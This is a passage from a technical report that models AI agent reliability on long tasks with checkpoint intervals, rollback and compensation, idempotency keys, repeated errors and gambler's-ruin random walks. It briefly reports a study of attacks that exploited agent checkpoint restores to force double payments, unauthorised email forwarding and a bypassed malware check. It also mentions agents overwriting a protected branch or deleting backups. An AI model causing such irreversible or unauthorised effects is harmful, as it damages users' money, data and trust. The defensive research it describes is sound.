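The agent first has to finish n − 1 steps in a row, which takes E(n − 1) steps on average, and then take one more. With probability 1 − s that last step fails and the agent starts again from nothing. So

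E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − s) × E(n).

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives

E(n) = (s^(−n) − 1)/(1 − s).

With a checkpoint after every 10 steps, the agent never has to get more than 11 steps right in a row, counting the save, which can also fail. Each such stretch takes 12.4 steps on average, and a 200-step task contains twenty of them.

| Steps in the task | Average cost without checkpoints | Average cost with a checkpoint every 10 steps |
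|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87 | 62 |
| 100 | 327 | 124 |
| 200 | 2,790 | 249 |
| 400 | 162,000 | 498 |

Going from 200 to 400 steps doubles the cost with checkpoints and multiplies it by 58 without them.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints cost time, and rare ones leave more work to redo. Let C be the cost of a checkpoint in steps, k the number of work steps between checkpoints, and f the failure rate per step. Saving adds C/k steps to each step of work. A failure strikes at a random point between two checkpoints and so loses about k/2 steps, which adds about fk/2. The total,

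C/k + fk/2,

is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

k = √(2C/f).

With C = 1 and f = 0.02, k is √100, or 10. Each term is then 0.1, so the rule gives 240 steps for the 200-step task. The exact figure of 249 is higher because the agent can also fail while saving or redoing lost work.

J. W. Young published this square-root rule in 1974, and J. T. Daly later refined it (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013, *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*). Daly's version adds the restore time to the average time between failures. If each restore took five steps, the best interval in the example would rise only from 10 to 10.5 steps.

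The checkpoint interval only needs to be approximately right. The 200-step task takes 258 steps with a checkpoint every 5 steps and 264 with one every 20. A designer who thinks failures are four times rarer than they are would choose an interval twice as long as the best one, and the task would take about 6 per cent more steps. This tolerance is useful because few people know their agent's failure rate to within a factor of two.

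In the running example (q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05), a run fails after 220 steps on average, so the best checkpoint interval is √(2 × 220), or about 21 steps. If the agent noticed every failure and could return to a sound checkpoint, "failed" would no longer be an absorbing state. The agent would always finish a task of 100 work units, in about 125 steps on average, whereas without checkpoints it finishes with probability 0.60. Restoring a checkpoint can't undo every action, so a direct failure rate u would still limit the half-life.

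### Errors inside the checkpoint

If an agent copies a wrong account number into its notes at step 12 and does not notice, the checkpoints at steps 20 and 30 will both contain the mistake, and returning to either one will restore it. In large scientific computations, engineers call such errors silent. For example, a flipped bit in memory can corrupt a result without stopping the program.

Aupy and colleagues proved that a delay in detecting silent errors does not change the best checkpoint interval, provided that the computer keeps every checkpoint and can determine when the error occurred. Their result corrected a formula by Lu, Zheng and Chien, who had added the delay to the time between failures. Like a longer restart, the delay adds the same amount of time per error whatever the interval. In the 200-step example, an average delay of 20 steps lengthens the run from 249 steps to about 350,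 and saving every 10 steps is still best.

The delay in detecting an error determines how many old checkpoints to keep. With a save every 11 elapsed steps, an error that stays hidden for 20 steps can get into two checkpoints, so the agent needs the third most recent. In general, the number of checkpoints to keep is the delay divided by the time between saves, rounded up, plus one.

If the delay varies, no fixed number of checkpoints is always enough. Suppose the agent notices a hidden error with probability 0.05 per step, so the average delay is also 20 steps. About a quarter of errors would then come before the oldest of three checkpoints, and about one in 200 before the oldest of ten. A 200-step task involves about five errors, so with three checkpoints roughly two thirds of runs would have to start from scratch at least once.

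Faster checkpoints can increase the risk of losing every sound checkpoint. Aupy and colleagues considered a computer that fails every 8.8 hours on average, takes about 17 minutes to detect a failure, and keeps three checkpoints during ten days of work. If saving takes ten minutes, the square-root rule gives an interval of about 100 minutes, and the risk is 1 in 2,617. If saving takes one minute, the interval drops below 35 minutes. The computer then wastes under 10 per cent of its time instead of 23 per cent, but the risk rises to one in two because the three checkpoints cover a much shorter period. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 requires an interval of about 110 minutes, which wastes 15 per cent of the time.

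An agent that keeps many checkpoints must also work out which one is sound. *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015) notes that it is often impossible to know when a silent error occurred. The usual remedy is to verify the state immediately before saving it. If the check is perfect, the latest checkpoint is always sound and the agent needs no others.

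Verification changes the rule for the checkpoint interval because the agent discovers an error only at the next check, so it loses all k steps instead of half of them. If a check takes V steps, the overhead is about (C + V)/k + fk, which is smallest at k = √((C + V)/f). With C and V both 1, that is again 10 steps, and the 200-step task takes about 290 steps.

An agent may be able to copy its files almost instantly, while a full test run is slow. It can then finish sooner by saving more often than it checks, and testing the unverified checkpoints only after it finds an error. Aupy and colleagues found that this helps only when saving is much faster than checking. With a 100-second check and a 6-second save, the best pattern had one check for every three checkpoints. When the check took only five times as long as the save, the best pattern had one check for every two checkpoints.

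These models assume that checks catch every error, but an agent's checks can miss some. If a test suite always misses a certain bug, every "verified" checkpoint saved after the bug appears may contain it, and rolling back further helps only if something else reveals the bug.

Agents that keep notes between tasks have the same problem on a longer timescale. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 real sessions with coding agents and identified 40 candidate cases in which an agent kept acting on an old record despite evidence that it no longer applied. Blocking the resulting action leaves the record in place, so it leads to the same action next time. Their system, StateWise, changes one record at a time to see whether the planned action changes, checks the records that affect it, and writes corrections back to storage before the agent plans again. In one example, a code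 branch is wrongly recorded as unprotected. The baseline agent proposes to overwrite the branch, while the agent with StateWise corrects the record and submits its change for review. On 150 test cases with corrupted records, StateWise acted correctly in 93.3 per cent and the baseline agent in 38.7 per cent.

### Restoring, undoing and compensating

"Rollback" can refer to several operations that leave different things unrepaired.

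| Operation | Example | What can remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the agent's own state | Return its context and notes to step 30 | Files, accounts and messages that it changed after step 30 |
| Restore the environment | Reset a repository or virtual machine to a snapshot | The agent's beliefs about what it has done, and everything outside the snapshot |
| Undo an outside effect | Give back a permission that the agent removed | Whatever other people did in the meantime |
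| Compensate | Refund a payment | Fees, and the time the customer was without the money |

Restoring only the files or only the agent's context can create an error. If the files go back to step 30 but the context doesn't, the agent acts as if it has fixed a bug that is back in the code. If the context goes back but the files don't, the agent may make the same change twice. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 system, AgentRewind, that saves the agent's context and a controlled environment together so that the two always match.

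Compensation comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into steps, each with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order (*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, 2026). An agent that books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that the conference is cancelled would cancel the hotel before the flight. Compensation can also fail, for instance if the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed.

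Holding an action back is often easier than compensating for it. *AstronOS* (2026), a runtime for agents that work on long tasks, checks the result of a step before committing it to the agent's recorded state, and a rejected result leaves that state unchanged. But a tool may act on the outside world before it returns a result, so such actions still need compensation or protection against repeats.

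The agent must also be unable to damage its own checkpoints. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping the means of recovery separate from anything that can fail along with the work. PocketOS's first set of backups was not separated in this way.

Checkpointing also does not detect errors. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but their annotator listed checkpointing in only one run as a control that would have both detected the error and reached it.

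### Actions repeated after a restore

Suppose an agent pays an invoice at step 34 and then has a harmless crash at step 37. It restores the checkpoint from step 30, which lists the invoice as unpaid, so it makes a second payment that can't be reversed.

Frequent checkpoints reduce this risk because the agent repeats fewer steps. In the 200-step example, restarting from scratch adds about 2,600 steps. Anthropic found that 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, the agent would repeat about 21 irreversible actions. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, it would repeat 0.2 on average. Saving immediately after every outside action removes most of the remaining risk, but the agent can still crash between the action and the save.

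A lost reply has the same effect without any rollback. The bank makes the payment, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent sees only an error. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 12 simulated business tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. It ran each task with and without the fault, and measured how often a method that succeeded without the fault also succeeded with it. A run with a duplicate payment or message did not count as a success. The table gives the combined results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, whose success rate without faults was 79 per cent.

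| Method | Recovery after a lost confirmation |
|---|---|
| Plain retrying, up to three times | 21.5% |
| Log of actions kept on the agent's side | 21.9% |
| Idempotency keys, where the server supports them | 33.2% |
| Idempotency keys supported by every server | 97.2% |

An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request. If the server has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. Only three of the 12 tasks used services that supported such keys, and with so few tasks, the improvement from 21.5 to 33.2 per cent narrowly missed statistical significance. The log did not help because it records only that the agent sent a request, not whether the server carried it out.

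The timing of the fault mattered more than the choice between the first three methods. When the connection failed before the server had changed anything, plain retrying recovered in 78 per cent of cases and produced no duplicates. On four of the tasks, Sah and colleagues also tested checking the outcome before retrying. This raised recovery from 43 to 75 per cent after a lost confirmation, and from zero to 26 per cent when the fault interrupted a change halfway. All the recoveries from interrupted changes came from one task, in which the agent could see what had already happened and continue from there.

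Idempotency keys are less reliable after a rollback than after a lost reply. In Sah and colleagues' tests, the software computed the key from the task, the tool and the details of the request. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint writes the request again, and if it words the payment reference differently, the key changes and the server treats the payment as new. Jarmak describes a safer order, in which the intention and a fixed identifier are recorded before the action, and any retry after a crash uses the same identifier.

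Attackers can also exploit the problem. Wang and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Wu and others of five agent frameworks with checkpoints, which demonstrated a double payment, unauthorised email forwarding and a bypassed malware check. The ACRFence defence logs irreversible effects outside the saved state. After a restore, the agent either receives the recorded result or starts an explicitly separate branch of the run. This works only if the system recognises which effects are irreversible. Wang and colleagues also cite LIMBO, a benchmark of duplicated actions, in which an idempotency key on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent.

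### Retries that repeat the mistake

All the cost formulas above, and the earlier formula for success over work units, assume that a retry has the same chance of success as a first attempt. This is reasonable when a stray particle makes a computer fail, but an agent that misread a document will probably misread it again.

Suppose that a fraction ρ of errors recurs on every retry, and that all other errors are fresh draws. Each work unit then has a chance ρq of being one that this agent never gets right. Even if the agent notices every error, loses nothing and retries without limit, the chance of finishing n units is at most

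(1 − ρq)^n.

The effective hazard is therefore at least ρq, and the coverage c cannot exceed 1 − ρ. The table gives half-lives in work units for q = 0.03.

| Errors that recur on every retry | Perfect noticing and unlimited retries | With r = 0.25 and b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | unlimited | 135 |
| 1 in 20 | 462 | 109 |
| 1 in 5 | 115 | 68 |
| 1 in 2 | 46 | 39 |
| All | 23 | 23 |

Checkpoints make the expected work grow linearly with task length, rather than exponentially, only when a retry can avoid the error. If one failure in ten recurs on every retry in the 200-step example, a third of the runs never finish. If one error in five recurs this way, an agent with perfect checkpoints has a shorter half-life than the running example has without checkpoints.

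One measurement suggests that recurrence is common. According to Wang and colleagues, 90.5 per cent of the edits that SWE-agent, a coding agent, made with the model GPT-4 eventually succeeded. Among edits with a failed attempt, only 57.2 per cent did. If retries were fresh draws and the agent kept trying, both figures would be close to 100. If recurrence caused all the remaining failures, ρ would be 0.43 for these edits. The true value may be lower, because an agent can also give up on an edit that another attempt would have fixed.

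Repeated runs of the same task show more directly whether retrying helps. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 per cent of all runs. If every task has the same 60 per cent chance, the score is 0.04 over many runs, and retrying is worthwhile. If the agent always succeeds on 60 per cent of the tasks and always fails on the others, the score is 1 and retrying is useless. The score is based on runs that start from the beginning. Retries from a checkpoint share more of their history, so they are probably more alike.

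An agent can quickly learn whether an error is the kind that recurs on retry. In the 200-step example with ρ = 0.1, a first failure at a step has a 10 per cent chance of being that kind. A second failure at the same step raises the chance to about 86 per cent, because two independent failures at one step are rare. The agent should then stop retrying from that checkpoint and change something, for example by going back to before it made the plan, using another model or asking the user.

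What the agent remembers of the failed attempt also affects the retry. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and others in which inserting wrong earlier outputs into a model's history reduced its later accuracy. That favours deleting the failed attempt from the context, as a rollback does. But an agent with no record of the attempt may repeat it. AgentRewind tries to get both benefits by resuming from the clean checkpoint with some information about the previous attempt.

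### Rollback systems for agents

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 build rollback into the software around the agent. STRATUS (2025) enforces a property called transactional no-regression, which *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud software, treats as a rollback mechanism for agents. Cordon holds back an agent's outward actions and checks them as a group before releasing any. Planarian takes snapshots of local state and records a compensating action for every remote change that a rollback can run. REVISE recomputes only the work that a later correction has invalidated.

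Wang and colleagues compare these last three, AgentRewind, ACRFence and three other works by what each can restore and how it treats effects that have already reached the outside world. Four of the eight are supported by experiments, and the others by proofs, attack demonstrations, a security analysis or a protocol design. The comparison does not include success rates, and every system still depends on how outside services handle repeated or reversed requests. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which the same recovery step rescued some runs and disrupted others that would have succeeded without it. Letting a separate component decide when to intervene raised the success rate.

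Measured gains from rollback are hard to interpret without a comparison with plain retrying, because any second attempt will raise an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 64 per cent of the time. A rollback system that allowed one extra attempt and raised the success rate from 40 to 64 per cent would therefore have shown no benefit beyond that attempt. A fair test would give both agents the same number of steps and let one retry without restoring an earlier state.

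Sah and colleagues compare their methods with plain retrying, but none of their methods uses rollback. They left checkpoint and restore out of the main comparison, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service.

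## Random walks, setbacks and gambler's ruin

In most of the chains so far, an error delays the agent or ends the run, but does not undo earlier progress. A real agent may also overwrite a file that worked, or spend money on stock that nobody buys, and then slowly make up the loss. The simplest model of such a run is a random walk. The agent's position is a whole number that rises by one with probability p at each step and falls by one (a setback) with probability 1 − p. The run succeeds if the position reaches N and fails for good if it reaches zero. The starting position is the agent's buffer, its distance from ruin. The average progress per step, or drift, is p − (1 − p), which is positive if p is above one half and negative if below.

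### The gambler's ruin formula

Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem, after a gambler who bets one coin at a time until she has N coins or none. Let S(i) be the chance of reaching N before zero from position i. After one step the agent is at i + 1 or at i − 1, so

S(i) = p × S(i + 1) + (1 − p) × S(i − 1),

with S(0) = 0 and S(N) = 1. Rearranging gives

S(i + 1) − S(i) = z × (S(i) − S(i − 1)), where z = (1 − p)/p.

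Each extra unit of buffer therefore adds z times as much to the chance of success as the unit before it. Adding up the gains from zero to i, and choosing S(1) so that S(N) comes out as 1, gives

S(i) = (1 − z^i)/(1 − z^N).

If p is one half, z is 1 and every unit adds the same amount, so S(i) = i/N.

LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, derives the formula from the same recurrence. It also describes how Abraham de Moivre found the answer in 1711 by giving the gamblers' counters new values that made an unfair game fair. In a simplified version of his argument, position i has the value z^i. A step forward multiplies the value by z and a step back divides it by z, so each step multiplies the average value by pz + (1 − p)/z, which equals 1. The average value at the end of the game therefore equals the value at the start, so z^i = S(i) × z^N + (1 − S(i)) ×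 1. Solving for S(i) gives the formula.

The table shows the chance of success from a buffer of 3.

| Chance of a step forward | Drift per step | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.716 | 0.704 | 0.704 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.13 | 0.015 | about 2 in a billion |

At p = 0.6, the probability of success levels off at 1 − z³, or 0.704, as the task gets longer. An agent at position 3 eventually hits zero with probability 0.30, one at position 10 with probability 0.017, and one at position 20 with probability 0.0003. Nearly all the risk of hitting zero comes early, so making the task five times longer barely increases it.

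At p = 0.5, the agent's average position never changes, so a run that starts at 3 ends at 3 on average. Since the run can end only at N or at zero, it reaches N with probability 3/N, and doubling N halves the chance of success.

At p = 0.45, the agent needs a lucky streak to overcome the drift, and a longer task needs a longer streak. Each extra unit of task length multiplies the chance of success by about 1/z, or 0.82, so the chance halves every 3.5 units. Starting with a buffer of 10 instead of 3 barely helps, since the agent still reaches 100 only about once in 80 million runs. At p = 0.6, the same change raises the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.98.

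The sign of the drift determines which of these curves applies, but the curves look alike on short tasks. Starting from a buffer of 3, an agent with p = 0.51 succeeds with probability 0.34 at N = 10 and 0.12 at N = 100. For an agent with p = 0.49, the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.002. A developer who tested both agents only on the short task would probably think them roughly equal.

In the three-state chain, by contrast, the probability of success falls exponentially with task length even for an agent that repairs most of its errors, because a run with 90 finished units is as close to permanent failure as a run with none. In the random walk, the probability levels off only because each finished unit also adds to the buffer. Whether that is realistic depends on what the buffer represents.

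### What an agent can run out of

Gambler's ruin best fits runs in which the agent manages money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its final net worth. *AutoVend* (2026) is a similar test over 180 simulated days, in which the agent starts with 39,920 in cash and pays rent, labour and a daily fee. Past success protects the agent because profits from good decisions can help cover losses from later mistakes. An agent that does nothing still pays these expenses, so its balance has a negative drift.

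A step or token budget works differently, because each step uses some of it whether or not the step succeeds, and good work doesn't extend it. The coding agents in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), for example, had at most 80 steps.

An allowance of repairs shrinks only when something goes wrong, but it is never refilled. The repair agent in *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), which fixes nearly correct code for AI accelerator chips, gets five repair rounds per task, with at most three for build errors. It is also limited to 240 turns per session and 600 per task, because without limits such a loop can alternate between failed states or damage code that partly works. Suppose that the agent in the running example (q = 0.03) can repair five errors perfectly and that a sixth ends the run. Its probability of finishing is 0.90 for 100 units, where the allowance usually lasts, but drops to 0.42 for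 200 units and 0.017 for 400.

A user's patience may lie somewhere in between, since mistakes and needless questions reduce it and a stretch of good work can restore it. Backups are a small buffer that agents seldom add to. In the database trials by Kaya and colleagues, the agents that deleted only a backup copy had moved one step closer to ruin.

In most other work, such as writing code or filling in forms, finished units don't protect the agent from a serious mistake. A coding agent with 90 working functions can lose them all to one bad command as easily as an agent with ten, so the plateau at 0.704 is a poor forecast for such tasks.

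### A floor instead of ruin

If an agent that fails at zero stays there and tries again, as it could with a sound checkpoint at the start of the task, it will eventually reach N whatever the drift. The interesting question is then how long that takes.

Let t(i) be the average number of steps needed to get from position i to i + 1. The agent takes one step, and with probability 1 − p it falls back, after which it has to climb from i − 1 to i and then from i to i + 1. So

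t(i) = 1 + (1 − p) × (t(i − 1) + t(i)), and therefore t(i) = 1/p + z × t(i − 1),

starting from t(0) = 1/p. At p = 0.6, the cost of a unit settles at 5 steps. At p = 0.5, each unit takes two steps more than the last. At p = 0.45, each unit takes over 22 per cent longer than the last. Adding up the units gives the average number of steps from the floor to N:

| Chance of a step forward | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 | Growth with N |
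|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 90 | 490 | linear |
| 0.5 | 110 | 420 | 10,100 | quadratic |
| 0.45 | 254 | 2,790 | 29 billion | exponential |

A floor turns a low chance of success into a long expected run. At p = 0.45, an agent with a floor is certain to finish a 100-unit task eventually, but it needs 29 billion steps on average, so it will not finish in practice. *AI Harness* (Zhong and Zhu, 2026), a theoretical study of the software that decides how to carry out an agent's proposed actions, treats staying within safe limits and reaching the goal as separate conditions, because such software can keep a run safe by stalling. Its condition for progress in a random environment is that the agent reaches the goal with certainty in a finite average time, which the agent at p = 0.45 does.

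A deadline makes ruin possible again. Within 80 steps, an agent starting from the floor has time on average to advance about 18 units at p = 0.6, 8 at p = 0.5 and 6 at p = 0.45. With a limit this tight, an agent with no drift (p = 0.5) performs about the same as one with negative drift (p = 0.45).

### Larger setbacks

An agent that gains one unit on each correct step and loses one on each error has a strong positive drift if it errs on 3 per cent of its steps. Starting from a buffer of 3 units, it would eventually fall to zero in only about 3 runs in 100,000. If an error instead sets the agent back d units on average, the drift is 0.97 − 0.03d units per step, which is positive only if d is below about 32. An agent with a low error rate can therefore still fail to make progress if a single error can destroy a day's work.

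The size of setbacks also affects the chance of success when the drift stays the same. An agent that gains one unit with probability 0.867 and otherwise loses five has a drift of 0.2, like the agent with p = 0.6 and single-unit setbacks. But from a buffer of 3, its long-run chance of success is 0.31 instead of 0.70, because its first error often ends the run. It would need a buffer of 13 to do as well. When the drift is negative, rare large setbacks reduce the chance of success less than frequent small ones. At a drift of −0.2, each extra unit of progress needed multiplies the chance of success by 0.67 if setbacks are one unit and by 0.93 if they are five, because a run with no setbacks is much more likely in the second case.

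De Moivre's method still works for such walks. The modeller finds a number α other than 1 for which α^i stays the same on average, and the probability of success then changes with N roughly as powers of α. *On the threshold for triangulations inside convex polygons* (2025), a paper in pure mathematics, restates the bounds that William Feller's probability textbook gives for jumps of limited size. Insurers have an almost identical problem, since premiums come in steadily and claims can be any size. *First passage problems for upwards skip-free random walks via the Φ,W,Z paradigm* (Avram and Vidmar, 2017) develops the general theory of walks that rise one unit at a time and fall by any amount, and applies it to a standard model of insurance risk.

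For agents, the size of a setback often depends on how long the error went unnoticed. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes a recovery procedure that searches backward through the run for the last stretch of steps that still served the user's goal, and lists the changes the agent made to the outside world after that point. The later the agent notices the error, the longer the list. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), coding agents extend their own earlier code at a series of checkpoints, so all later checkpoints build on any poor design choice made at an earlier one.

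Suppose that an error in the running example stays hidden for L steps, and that the agent then discards the faulty step and everything after it. Its average progress is

0.97/(1 + 0.03L)

sound units per step, which is 0.84 for a delay of 5 steps, 0.61 for 20 and 0.24 for 100. Long delays make the agent slow, but this drift never becomes negative, because the agent loses only work that it did after the error. A rollback to a sound checkpoint just before the error has the same effect.

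The drift can become negative only if errors also destroy earlier, sound work. Suppose an error spoils one finished unit for each step it stays hidden. The agent then gains about 32 units between errors and loses L units to each error, where L is the delay in steps before the error is detected, so it moves backwards on average once L exceeds about 32.

One benchmark suggests that coding agents don't often do this kind of damage. *ChainSWE* (2026) has agents fix several bugs in turn in the same code. Of 663 failures on the second and third bugs, 318 resulted from the agent's own earlier patches. Where a failure could be traced to a single shared file, the earlier patch had far more often left something out than changed too much. After an omission, the agent's real position is lower than it seems, and the later failure reveals this without destroying anything. But an agent fixing a few bugs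 can do far less damage than one with access to a live database.

### Random walks in research on agents

Few agent papers of 2025 and 2026 use such walks, and the clearest example applies the gambler's ruin formula to votes instead of progress through a task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covers a single move, and their system, MAKER, repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead.

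In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single alternative. The correct answer's lead is then a random walk that starts at zero and ends at k or −k, which is the same as a gambler who starts with k coins and stops at 2k. The formula simplifies to

1/(1 + z^k).

If a single call is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a lead of three votes selects a wrong move about once in a million moves, so all 1,048,575 moves are correct with probability 0.34. A lead of four votes raises this to 0.99. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error using a lead of three and the small model gpt-4.1-mini, whose error rate was well below 1 per cent.

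The drift has to be positive here too. If the model is wrong more than half of the time, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The votes also have to be independent. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because when they kept them, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence predicts. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The task was also unusually favourable. Every call received the correct strategy, and the votes took place before a move had any effect, so wrong votes added to the bill without undoing finished work.

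Other papers use the idea more loosely. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes a random-walk component in the behavior of agents that usually succeed at a task but sometimes stray from the usual sequence of steps. The further they stray, the less likely they are to return, and one step off the usual path raises by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step is also off it. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) presents a theoretical model of teams of agents that edit a shared memory. At each step, corrections remove a share γ of the present error and new errors add ν, so the average error settles at ν/γ, which is 0.2 when γ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02. Neither paper estimates how often an agent gains or loses a unit of finished work, so there is still no measured value of p to put into the formula.

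### Where the walk fits badly

Progress can rarely be measured on a single scale. An agent can pass more tests while making its code harder to extend, and undoing work can bring it closer to the goal. Studies of written and internal reasoning disagree on whether backtracking is a good sign. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), the models dropped one answer for another in 32 per cent of cases, and their accuracy was 34 per cent higher in those cases. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) found fewer signs of backtracking in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. The first study measured changes in the leading answer, while the second measured words that signal a rethink. Hard problems may also cause both more backtracking and more mistakes. Counting every reversal as a setback would underestimate the drift of an agent that reverses for good reasons.

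The agent may also not know its position, and then it can't tell when to stop or ask for help. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested whether language models can report which stage of a task they have reached, and found that their reports changed with the conditions for continuing even when their progress was the same. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the agent's reasoning never flagged the error in 38.5 per cent of runs that contained a mistake. A checker doesn't always help. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes repair loops in which the share of solutions that pass the check keeps rising while the share that are correct peaks and then falls. After the peak, the measured drift is still positive although the real drift is negative, so further repair leaves fewer solutions correct.

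A constant p is probably the least realistic assumption. The recurrence still works if p depends on the position, as in the version of the problem in *Once-excited random walks on general trees* (2026), but the results can be very different. Suppose that p is 0.6 below position 50 and 0.45 from there on, perhaps because the agent's code has become hard to change. From a buffer of 3, the chance of reaching 100 before zero is still 0.70. But the agent hovers around position 50 until a rare streak of successes carries it to 100, and with a floor at zero this takes 1.9 million steps on average, compared with 490 at a constant 0.6. Nearly all of these runs would fail under any realistic step limit, although the agent was never in danger of ruin after the early steps.

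Some evidence suggests that the drift does change. In *ChainSWE*, the agent's earlier patches accounted for 43 per cent of failures on the second bug and 52 per cent on the third. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model GLM-4.5 Air ended 1 per cent of its runs on short tasks before finishing the first subtask, but 25 per cent on very long ones, so its chance of an early step forward depended on how much work remained.

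On Vending-Bench, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it suddenly falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks. These breakdowns do not clearly coincide with the model's context window filling up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but only $476 in the worst. A random walk with a fixed positive drift also produces a few bad runs, but those fail through a series of small losses near zero, not because the agent stops running the business.

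The drift can also depend on the task more than on the agent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 coding requests each. On 16 per cent of the chains, all ten models failed at the first attempt, and on another 16 per cent none did. If failures were independent, fewer than one chain of either kind would be expected. The difficulty lay in particular requests, which in the walk are positions where p is close to zero. An agent that advances easily everywhere else will still get stuck there.

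## When success stops falling exponentially with length

Success levels off as tasks get longer in a random walk with positive drift, but falls exponentially in the three-state chain. Exponential decline is therefore not a general law about long tasks. It follows from four premises:

- The set of states stays the same however long the task is.
- The rates q, r, b and u depend neither on how far the agent has got nor on the length of the task.
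- The agent can reach permanent failure from wherever it is.
- There is no deadline.

If the states and rates stay the same, the renewal argument applies, and every unit multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. That factor is below one because the run can fail during any unit, and without a deadline, time spent on repairs does not lower it. The chance of completing n units is therefore s^n, or more generally the geometric tail derived earlier. Fixed rates are the most doubtful premise, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats them as an assumption to test against logs, which should be split into segments if the test fails.

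Adding states as runs get longer breaks the exponential argument only if the new states are safer or more dangerous than the old ones. The chain that counts finished units needs about 200 states for 100 units, but each unit adds a copy of the same two states, so the argument still holds.

### No permanent failure

If the agent in the running example (q = 0.03, r = 0.25) can always repair its errors, so that b and u are zero, it spends r/(q + r), or 89 per cent, of its steps on track in the long run, as in the earlier chain with repair. *Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior* (Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan, 2024) uses the same formula for a server that breaks down and is repaired.

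The agent eventually finishes every task, so only the cost depends on length. Let E be the average number of steps per unit. The agent takes one step, and with probability q it makes an error, spends 1/r steps repairing it and starts the unit again. So

E = 1 + q × (1/r + E), and therefore E = (1 + q/r)/(1 − q).

This is 1.12/0.97, or about 1.15 steps per unit. Using only the share on track would give 1/0.89, or 1.12, but a step on which the agent makes an error also completes nothing.

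The time to finish a task grows linearly with its length only if the agent keeps its finished units. *On Modeling the Performance and Reliability of Multi-Mode Computer Systems* defines the completion time of a job as the total time a server takes to do a given amount of work, and distinguishes servers that resume an interrupted job from servers that repeat it. An agent that restarts the whole task after every error also finishes eventually, but the time it takes grows exponentially with length.

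Restarting is even worse when task lengths vary. Suppose each step fails with probability 0.02, and task lengths vary at random, with a fixed chance at each step that the task ends there. If the tasks average 50 steps or more, the rare long ones take so many steps to complete, counting failed attempts, that the average is infinite. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues prove that completion times under restarts can have a power-law tail even when very long tasks are exponentially rare.

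Resets are one way to prevent permanent failure. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, compares an agent that is never reset, and so could get stuck permanently at any step, with one that returns to the start every T steps. Over a long enough period the second agent will fail too, but it loses at most T steps each time.

### Adding a deadline

The table shows the chance that this agent, which can repair every error, finishes within a step limit proportional to the length of the task.

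| Units in the task | Limit of 1.1 steps per unit | Limit of 1.2 steps per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | under one in a million | over 0.9999 |

The two limits differ by only 9 per cent, but one is below the average of 1.15 steps per unit and the other is above it. The time for n units is a sum of n independent times, so its average grows in proportion to n, while its standard deviation is only 1.08√n steps. On long tasks, almost every run therefore takes close to 1.15 steps per unit. At 10,000 units, success rises from 5 to 95 per cent as the limit goes from 1.14 to 1.17 steps per unit. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 11* (2011) gives the general theorem, a central limit theorem for renewals, which here are finished units.

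Short tasks behave differently because 74 per cent of 10-unit runs contain no error and need no spare steps, so success under the looser limit dips before it rises. The sudden drop shown earlier, under a single limit of 120 steps for all tasks, comes from the same threshold. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the drop would occur at about 866 units.

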